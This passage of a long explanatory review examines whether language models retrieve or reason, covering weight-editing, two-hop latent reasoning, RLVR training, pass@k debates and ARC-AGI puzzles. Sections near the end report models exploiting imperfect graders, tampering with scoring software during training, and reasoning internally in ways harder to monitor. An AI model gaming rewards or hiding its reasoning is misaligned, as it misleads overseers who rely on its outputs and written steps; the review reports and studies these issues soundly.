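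Accuracy was lowest when the researchers had replaced about half of the names and numbers with invented ones, and it partly recovered as they replaced the rest. The model has stored facts that contradict a half-altered article, but few that contradict a wholly fictitious one. Training in written reasoning didn't remove the effect of familiarity. The version of Olmo 3 7B trained this way scored 15 points higher than the ordinary version on reasoning questions about real articles, but only 12.6 points higher on questions about fictitious ones.

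In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a model's memory and written reasoning in conflict. They trained the model to associate each question it had answered correctly with a particular wrong answer. They also added a misleading remark to its written reasoning, such as a claim that a reliable expert favors option B, and observed which answer it gave.

Both kinds of interference worked, and worked better when they pointed to the same wrong answer. When they pointed to different wrong answers, the model sometimes followed the planted memory and sometimes the remark. On mathematics and logic questions, one model with 8 billion weights followed each about 38% of the time. Models resisted both kinds of interference more often when they were larger, when the subject was mathematics or logic, and when they had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Models that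 had learned by imitating another model's written solutions were more likely to make up reasoning to support the planted answer.

The researchers also tracked the probabilities of the planted and correct answers as the model wrote. When the final answer came from reasoning, the planted answer was more probable at first but lost probability step by step, while the correct answer gained. When the final answer came from memory, the planted answer remained more probable throughout. This is good evidence that a model can have an answer before it starts reasoning, and that reasoning sometimes changes it.

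The misleading remark is a weaker test of reasoning because a model that defers to an expert's opinion at the end of its own correct derivation is being suggestible rather than following an argument. A subtle error in the derivation itself would separate the two better.

### Signs inside the network

Retrieval should leave a different trace in the network from reasoning, because a stored answer can be available before the model writes anything. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang and colleagues looked for this difference by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct option from the vector at the last position before the answer. Their baseline was the accuracy of always choosing the most common option.

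For the model Qwen2.5 7B, the probe beat the baseline by 69 and 22 percentage points on two tests of knowledge, but by only 18 and 11 points on two tests of reasoning. For two other models, the probe barely beat the baseline on the reasoning tests. The definition predicts these results if the answer to a reasoning question doesn't yet exist when the model begins to write. But a simple probe can miss information that the network holds in a more complicated form.

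Another measurement, the proportion of numbers in the network's vectors that were close to zero, was misleading because it largely reflected how the questions ended. The tests differed clearly in the lower layers, but when the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every question, most of the differences shrank and the order of the tests changed. The measurement showed no significant difference between knowledge and reasoning.

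### Removing memorized text from the weights

Removing part of a network and testing which abilities survive gives stronger evidence than observing a difference inside it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They wanted to delete the parts of the weights that a model uses to recite passages from its training text, without having to list those passages.

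Their method relies on the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. The loss on a memorized passage curves sharply in a few directions, because a small change in them is enough to spoil the exact wording. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so they looked almost flat when the researchers averaged over a large amount of text. Directions that matter for many texts kept a high curvature.

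To find the flat directions, they wrote a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = c₁₁u₁v₁ᵀ + c₁₂u₁v₂ᵀ + c₂₁u₂v₁ᵀ + ...

Each vector v is a pattern in the numbers that enter the matrix, and each vector u is a pattern in how the loss responds to the numbers that leave it. The coefficient c gives the amount of each piece. The researchers measured the strength of every pattern over about 20 million tokens of text, then multiplied the strengths of each piece's two patterns to estimate its curvature. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They applied this to feed-forward matrices in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model.

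Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterward, it could recite 3.4%. The effect on other abilities varied greatly:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
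| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Word-for-word recitation | 3% to 16% |

The model could still find a fact in a document, but it was worse at recalling one from its weights. Its recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely declined, while its accuracy on who heads a company fell by 78%. Logical reasoning sometimes improved. So retrieval and at least some kinds of reasoning depend on different parts of the weights, even though no one designed the network that way.

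Surprisingly, the edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall, even though arithmetic transforms information by the definition. One problem asked for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it added them up to 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorized many arithmetic answers, as people memorize 7 × 8. Or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, which would look flat in the average for the same reason that a memorized passage does. If the second explanation is right, the method separates widely used parts of the network from narrowly used ones, a distinction that only partly matches the one between reasoning and memory.

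The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and the researchers had searched for the layers where editing worked best. They don't claim to have erased the memories permanently, since further training can bring such memories back.

### Whether one direction separates the two

Hong and colleagues made a simpler claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025). Under their account, a vector inside the network that points further along one fixed direction would indicate that the model is reasoning, and one that points the other way would indicate recall. Other researchers have since used such a direction to guide reinforcement learning, keeping it fixed throughout training.

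In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. Nabi averaged the model's vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other to get the direction. This direction classified 99.75% of the questions correctly, matching a probe that could use all 1,024 numbers in each vector.

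But a program that only counted the words in each question was 96% accurate without looking inside the model. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, so the direction may indicate the subject of a question more than how the model answers it. A better test would use the same vocabulary for both groups, for instance by comparing questions about one stored fact with questions that require combining two.

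Nabi then examined a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. A newly calculated direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it was about 63 degrees away from the original on average (a cosine of 0.453). A direction measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the model afterward. Nabi tested only one small model and one training run, and did not intervene in the network to find out whether the direction affects how the model answers.

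### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Two-hop questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", avoid some of these problems because each part is simple recall and only the combination is reasoning. If a model can write out its steps, it first writes "John Lennon". The name then goes through all the layers, like any other word in the text, and the model can look up his spouse.

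If the model has to answer immediately, both lookups must happen in one pass through the layers. An earlier layer has to produce Lennon from *Imagine*, and a later layer has to produce Yoko Ono from Lennon. If the link from *Imagine* to Lennon is in layer 20 and the link from Lennon to Ono is only in layer 10, the network identifies Lennon after it has already passed the layer it needs next.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that the order in which facts are stored across layers should not alone cause complete failure. If networks spread facts evenly over the layers, a random pair would be in the right order about half the time. They tested whether models could combine invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on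 693 such pairs of facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question, so the models could learn the task.

On the remaining 243 pairs, the models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing, but did no better than chance without it. The researchers then trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher ones. The model still failed to combine the facts without writing, even though they were now stored in the right order.

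The results were better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or when the prompt contained both. The model could also combine an invented fact with a real one learned in pretraining. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created that person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of facts, it was right about 20% of the time. It knew almost all the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored roughly 64% if it had combined them reliably. The 20% score is low, but it shows that a model can perform both steps internally, since no training text could have linked an invented person to the answer.

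Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failures come from how the network represents the name that links the two facts. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to produce Hay as an output, but looking up Hay's birthplace requires Hay as an input. The vector the network learns for producing the name may not work for looking up facts about it.

Evidence from small networks supports this explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts. It learned to combine two facts if the second had been part of other two-hop questions during training, but failed if the second had appeared in training only by itself. In the failed cases, the lower layers still found the middle name correctly. Training had never required the upper layers to look up a fact from that name's vector, because the lower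 layers found the answers to single-fact questions and the upper layers only passed them on.

The researchers largely fixed this by making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. The network ran the same layers twice, with the output of the first run as the input to the second. Any fact it could look up in the first run was also available in the second, so the order in which the layers stored facts no longer mattered. Writing an intermediate step has a similar effect in an ordinary model, because it sends the result back to the first layer.

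Success on questions about real people is harder to interpret, because a model can often skip the middle step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" without working out the year, because it was trained on many texts that mention both her and the country. The researchers therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

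Such shortcuts may help explain a finding by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They decoded the vectors inside two models to see when each name became available. With two facts, the middle name came before the answer, as expected, but with four, the answer could appear in an earlier layer than the first of the names that should lead to it. They conclude that models recall many related facts at once and then select among them, instead of always following the chain link by link. Shortcuts probably also explain some of why Llama 3 8B was right on 59% of the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, compared with 20% in the experiment with invented people.

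*Physics of Language Models* reports that two-hop reasoning emerges slowly, and trouble recalling facts does not explain this because the prompt contained all the facts needed. Three short sentences gave three people's birth years, three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the model had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Even the largest models tested did not reliably beat guessing, which would score 33.3%.

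Larger and newer models do better. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported in early 2026 that the strongest models had become much better at two-hop questions about real facts and could answer some three-hop ones without writing out the steps. A small model's failure therefore doesn't establish a fixed limit, although each additional step still has to fit into the same number of layers.

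### Building the two apart

If retrieval and reasoning depend partly on different weights, it may be possible to build a model that keeps the reasoning and leaves out most of the facts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls this a "cognitive core" and imagines a model with perhaps a few billion weights that looks things up instead of storing encyclopedic knowledge. Merullo and colleagues also suggest that their results might make smaller, specialized reasoning models possible, though they did not try to train one.

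In 2025, Seungwook Han and colleagues argued that learning from human text ties reasoning too closely to the subjects of that text. They proposed a more radical separation, in which a system learns to reason from the start through reinforcement learning on artificial tasks and has a separate memory for facts.

DeepSeek's Engram, published in January 2026, makes a smaller change to the network. It adds a large table of vectors to an ordinary transformer, which looks up entries directly from the last few tokens. The network can then recognize a familiar phrase, such as a person's full name, without several layers of processing. DeepSeek reported better results on reasoning tests as well as knowledge tests. It attributes the reasoning gains to the early layers doing less routine recognition, which leaves more of the network's depth for reasoning. This is plausible because networks can run short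 of layers on two-hop questions.

Training can also discourage retrieval. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a correct answer even if the model remembered it and invented the reasoning afterward. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* describes a method that alternates this training with steps that make the model forget memorized answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on mathematics and logic from 72.5% to 86.9%, and adding the forgetting steps raised it to 89.1%. In other subjects, the forgetting steps added 1.2 points. These small gains suggest that memorized answers were not the main limit on the model's accuracy.

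The objection to all these designs is that skilled reasoning depends on stored knowledge. The edited model that counted sheep could still reason logically but had lost its arithmetic, so it got the problem wrong. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease will not think to search for it, however good the search engine is. Experts also recognize familiar patterns at once, which saves them from working through every possibility. In MemoReason, models answered more accurately about familiar subjects, even though the article they were given contained everything they needed.

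Supporters of a cognitive core can reply that it could still keep the times table, the meanings of words, common facts and the names of most diseases, and look up details such as the founding years of towns. The measurements support this division. Merullo's edit left the most common facts intact, and in Li's comparison of open models, small models kept getting better at reasoning while their knowledge of rare facts stayed almost the same. In medicine or law, though, an expert needs extensive knowledge to know what to look up, and a model small enough to run on a phone may not have room for it.

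## How models are trained to reason in written steps

A small model often cannot combine two stored facts unless it first writes down the name that links them. Longer problems need many such intermediate results. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write them out, often over thousands of words, before giving an answer. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates the ability to reason or brings out an ability the model already gained in pretraining.

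### Why writing adds computation

In one pass, a transformer must do all its computation within a fixed number of layers, whether the question needs two steps of reasoning or a page of algebra. Each layer performs many operations at once, but it can use only the results of earlier layers.

Some long problems fit within that limit. To sum 1,024 numbers, a network can add them in pairs, add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Other problems seem to allow no such shortcut. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by 77, and repeating the process with that remainder. Starting from 3, this gives 9, 4, 16 and 25, each calculated from the number before it. If the divisor has hundreds of digits and nobody has factored it, no known method gets the millionth result without calculating the earlier ones.

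Without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence. Writing gets around this limit by sending each result back to the first layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes how T written steps raise the number of sequential operations to T. In the paper's experiments on three tasks thought to be serial, transformers that wrote nothing either needed many layers or could not solve the tasks.

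The number of written steps has to grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different amounts of writing add for an input of length n:

- About log n steps add very little.
- About n steps let a transformer recognize every regular language. These are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one reading, such as which of five cups hides a ball after a long series of swaps.
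- A polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³, lets it solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

A transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can if there is no limit on how much it writes, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The proofs of this result show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

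A network can also gain sequential steps by running its layers several times for each token, as Zhang and colleagues' small network did. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that written steps allow, with as many repetitions as there are written steps. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese edition of an explainer by Sebastian Raschka. If he is right, these models still need to write out steps for a problem that takes thousands of them in sequence.

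### Learning from checkable answers

In 2022, researchers found that large models reasoned better if the prompt simply told them to think step by step. Developers could also train models to imitate worked solutions, but somebody has to write those, and published solutions usually leave out the false starts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only problems whose answers a program can check. The training program repeats these steps:

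1. It gives the model a problem, such as an equation with a known solution or a coding task with a set of tests.
2. The model writes several attempts. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and those in worse ones less probable.

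In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the most widely used version, the comparison in step 4 is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Rare successes count for more, as do rare failures:

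| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. This makes hard problems inefficient to learn from, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get at least one success in a group of eight only about 8% of the time.

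One lucky group should not change the model too much, so the program also limits each update. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A the advantage of the attempt. Training maximizes the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" keeps r within the given range. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 earns nothing more in that update.

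Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, training reinforces both. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that, among attempts that reached the right answer, the reasoning was worse on problems the model rarely solved. On one group of hard problems, training did little to improve the reasoning. The paper concludes that rewarding this "fake reasoning" makes the training signal noisy.

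### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, but did not publish the training method. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that the first results that convinced him the training would scale came in mid-2023.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of its training method. The company applied GRPO to its base model, DeepSeek-V3, without first showing it any worked solutions. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked section. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students. During training, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches without being programmed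 to.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It also trained smaller models to imitate R1's written solutions, a method known as distillation. A model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the same competition when trained by distillation, compared with 47.0% when trained directly by reinforcement learning.

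Other developers soon applied the same approach to code, problems with diagrams, and agents that use software. Researchers also proposed many variants of the algorithm, but the choice among them seems to matter little. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them under the same conditions and found nearly identical results.

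### Whether the base model could already do it

Yue's team questioned whether this training teaches models anything new. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions trained by reinforcement learning. They gave both many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

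If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

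With one attempt, the trained models did better, by almost 30 points in one case. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Longer training widened the difference. In one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

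A test with only two problems, using invented numbers, illustrates how a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other:

| Model | Chance of solving problem A per attempt | Chance of solving problem B per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful on the first problem but left it unable to solve the second. Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern. Training increased both the number of problems that models almost always solved and the number that they never solved. Base models could solve nearly all the AIME problems that their trained versions could. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's written solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

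They concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already reach more efficiently, but does not give it new ones. Distillation did expand what a model could solve. A 7-billion-weight model trained to imitate R1's solutions solved a much larger share of problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given.

### What many attempts can prove

A model with hundreds of tries may simply guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved. On AIME, the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. The pattern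 also held for code, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

A model would almost never produce a valid solution hundreds of tokens long by guessing, so a base model that does so in 1% of its attempts must have learned a good deal about solving the problem. This supports the view that pretraining supplies the ability.

But people wouldn't normally say a model can do something if it succeeds 1% of the time. Someone has to pick out the correct attempt from 256, which requires knowing the answer or having a program that can check it. Large differences in reliability also look small in pass@256, which is 92% for a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries and almost 100% for one that succeeds half the time.

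Repeated failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time. Yue and colleagues showed that the base models solved more than expected, but their test cannot establish exactly what a model can and cannot do.

The distinction between finding solutions more reliably and gaining new ones also weakens as problems get longer. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete a 50-step solution about 0.5% of the time, so it will probably succeed at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model completes the solution about 61% of the time. For a 500-step solution, the base model's chance is about 1 in 10²³, so it would not succeed in any feasible number of attempts. The trained model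 succeeds about once in 150 attempts. Training has made a practically impossible problem solvable without teaching the model any new kind of step.

### Replies from longer and harder training

Yue and colleagues trained on fairly easy problems for a limited time and left open whether much more training would change the result. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers addressed this in a project called ProRL, training a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model improved most on the tasks where it had originally done worst. On some puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded consistently.

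*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) proposes as an explanation that a network can go through a "lazy" phase, in which it mostly reuses what it learned earlier, and that extended training on unfamiliar problems gradually moves it out of that phase. Training on hard problems raised the average score only modestly but did the most to expand the range of problems the model could solve. The paper still describes the wider question as under debate.

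*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the inference that a model has learned nothing new if its pass@256 score falls. When a model makes eight attempts at each problem during training, most updates come from problems it can already solve. These updates make its answers more uniform and lower pass@256. The average score can therefore fall while the model gains some abilities and loses others.

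The paper tests this in two ways. The first test follows a fixed set of problems that the base model had failed to solve, a noticeable fraction of which became solvable during training. But the base model could have had a very low success rate on some of these, and might have solved them with another 256 attempts. In the second, more convincing test, only problems with no success in eight attempts contributed to the updates, and the trained model's pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed depends at least partly on the choice of training problems.

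*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports higher scores than the base model's at both 1 and 256 attempts, across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new approach reliable. This shows that a developer can extend a model's reasoning after pretraining, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates reasoning by itself, because the teacher supplies the new approach.

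Researchers have also looked inside the network for reasoning that training adds. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity, and scored how closely each was associated with reasoning. Most of the features that training strengthened already existed in the base model. But 13 others scored close to zero at the start and rose steadily, which the paper presents as evidence that training created them.

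*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a narrower test. It finds that training changed the probabilities of different outputs but did not reshape the network's internal representations of arithmetic errors. The two results are compatible if training mostly amplifies what the network already has and adds a little. Also, even if early measurements don't detect a feature, the network may already have had the parts needed to form it.

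Whatever training adds may not carry over to harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), models learned to solve artificial tasks by the intended strategy, then fell back on a fragile alternative on harder, less familiar problems. The intended strategy worked on the training tasks, so the failure did not come from a base model too weak to learn it.

Overall, the evidence supports the middle position of *Physics of Language Models*, that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing reasoning but long runs can extend it. How far they can extend it is still uncertain.

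### What pretraining has to supply

If pretraining supplies much of the ability to reason, the training text should contain something that teaches it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents responsible using influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted for more in training. They applied the method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from their pretraining text.

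For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a largely different set of documents. For simple mathematics problems, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. The same documents tended to influence the model's responses to many problems of the same type, and they often demonstrated a method, such as a formula or a piece of code for finding the slope of a line.

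The researchers call this procedural knowledge. A model that has read many explanations of how to calculate a slope can apply the method to numbers that appear in none of them, rather than looking up an answer. In Chollet's terms, the model has stored programs as well as facts. This helps explain why later training may mostly teach a base model when to use abilities it already has.

The study covered simple problems and only a small part of the pretraining text, so the models may have learned from influential documents outside the sample. Other experiments support the general idea. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained small networks on sequences generated by explicit algorithms, with no facts about the world. Different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning skills. Models can therefore learn procedures from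 data that contains no encyclopedic knowledge, as the proposals for separating reasoning from memory require.

Better pretraining does not account for all the progress, though. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki argues that most methods in modern AI are "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to compress text. He also gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models on a set of the company's own code, which hardly fell for years. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss, also called log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times faster.

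In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The comparison shows how much a model can gain in reasoning while its ability to predict text stays about the same, but it doesn't settle whether the later training created abilities or brought out ones that GPT-4's base model already had.

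The comparison is imperfect because the test set is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the loss. Since early 2026, both kinds of training have improved together. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after the company upgraded to a base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, though later training may have improved at the same time.

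### When no program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a history essay, a legal opinion or a business plan has no answer key to base one on. Developers can write a task so that a computer can check the answer, for instance by asking for a proof in a formal language. Otherwise, they commonly have people or another AI model grade the work, often against a list of criteria. Training then makes the model more likely to produce whatever the grader scores highly, which may not be good work.

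Mowshowitz thinks this has happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". His impression is based on his own use and other people's reports, and it does not establish how OpenAI trained the model. But the behavior he describes is what one would expect if a model had learned to satisfy an imperfect grader.

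Even tasks designed for training can reward the wrong thing. According to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Axios, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after finding unwanted behavior. A later internal review flagged problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including incorrectly set up tasks and opportunities to cheat. A model may cheat, for example, by tampering with the software that scores its work instead of solving the problem.

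Developers also hope that habits learned on checkable problems, such as testing an assumption or trying a second approach, will carry over to work that no program can grade. There is some reason to doubt this, because learned strategies collapsed on unfamiliar tasks even though those tasks were still artificial problems with definite answers. Reasoning will probably continue to improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where models get no reward for a wrong answer, and less evenly in fields where a persuasive mistake can earn a high score.

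### Whether the written steps do the work

A model can write a long explanation and give a correct answer without having needed the explanation. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much models' answers depended on their written steps, and whether those steps were enough to support the answer. Reinforcement learning did not generally improve either. On many of the puzzles tested, the models could find the answer without writing any steps, so training could raise their accuracy without making the steps more useful.

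The exceptions were tasks on which training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points, where the answers came to depend more on the written steps. This fits the theory that writing out steps matters most when a problem needs more sequential computation than one pass allows, though the paper did not measure how many steps each task requires.

Models can also do more than before without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in tests for the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models. Wang, Low and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better pretraining and some changes to the network's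 design improve this ability, which suggests that more of the reasoning now takes place inside the network, before the model writes anything.

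## Tests on problems that stored knowledge does not answer

Models train on so many exercises and worked solutions that they can pass many reasoning tests partly from memory. A stricter test uses problems whose solutions nobody has written down. François Chollet has been designing such problems since 2019 to test his argument that a trained network alone cannot be intelligent. Mathematical questions that people have tried and failed to answer are another source.

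### Chollet's argument

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and less practice is more intelligent. Skill itself is a poor guide because developers can raise it with more training data or more built-in knowledge, according to *ARC-AGI Series* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but its search method was useful only for similar board games.

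Chollet claims that a trained network is a static database, which can only retrieve what it stores. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that intelligence requires both extracting reusable ideas from experience and recombining them on the spot to fit a new situation. He thinks that training achieves the first, though with far more data than a person needs, and that a fixed network cannot do the second at all.

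If both premises are true, a network will fail on any problem, even an easy one, that differs enough from its training data. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The trick question with equal weights had appeared many times in its training data. Chollet also points out that base models grew by a factor of about 50,000 between 2019 and 2025, while their scores on his first set of puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%.

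The conclusion holds only for a network that answers directly. In late 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It scored 76% on those puzzles at about $200 each, and 88% at more than $20,000 each. Chollet accepted this as the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model, meaning the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. He objected mainly to how much computing o3 needed. He now says that systems can handle novelty if they search or learn while working on a problem, which is a considerable retreat from the idea that deep learning can only retrieve. In his 2019 paper, he suggested that a program as good at the puzzles as people could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and possibly "fully incorrect".

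His definition of intelligence is also a choice. ARC Prize rejects the common definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, but an employer may not care how many examples a system needed to learn its job. His definition is more useful for deciding whether a model can do more than retrieve stored knowledge, because a model cannot have stored the solution to a truly new problem.

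### Puzzles with an unstated rule

The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, then one more grid without its partner. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the second grid, the line continues to the obstacle and bounces off it. The solver has to infer this rule and draw the missing grid with every cell correct.

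Each puzzle has its own rule. Solving them requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which children have from a very early age. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that one shape can be inside another and that small collections can be counted. The puzzles don't require language or facts about the world.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the colored objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, compared with 53% on the first test. They treat scores below 5% as noise.

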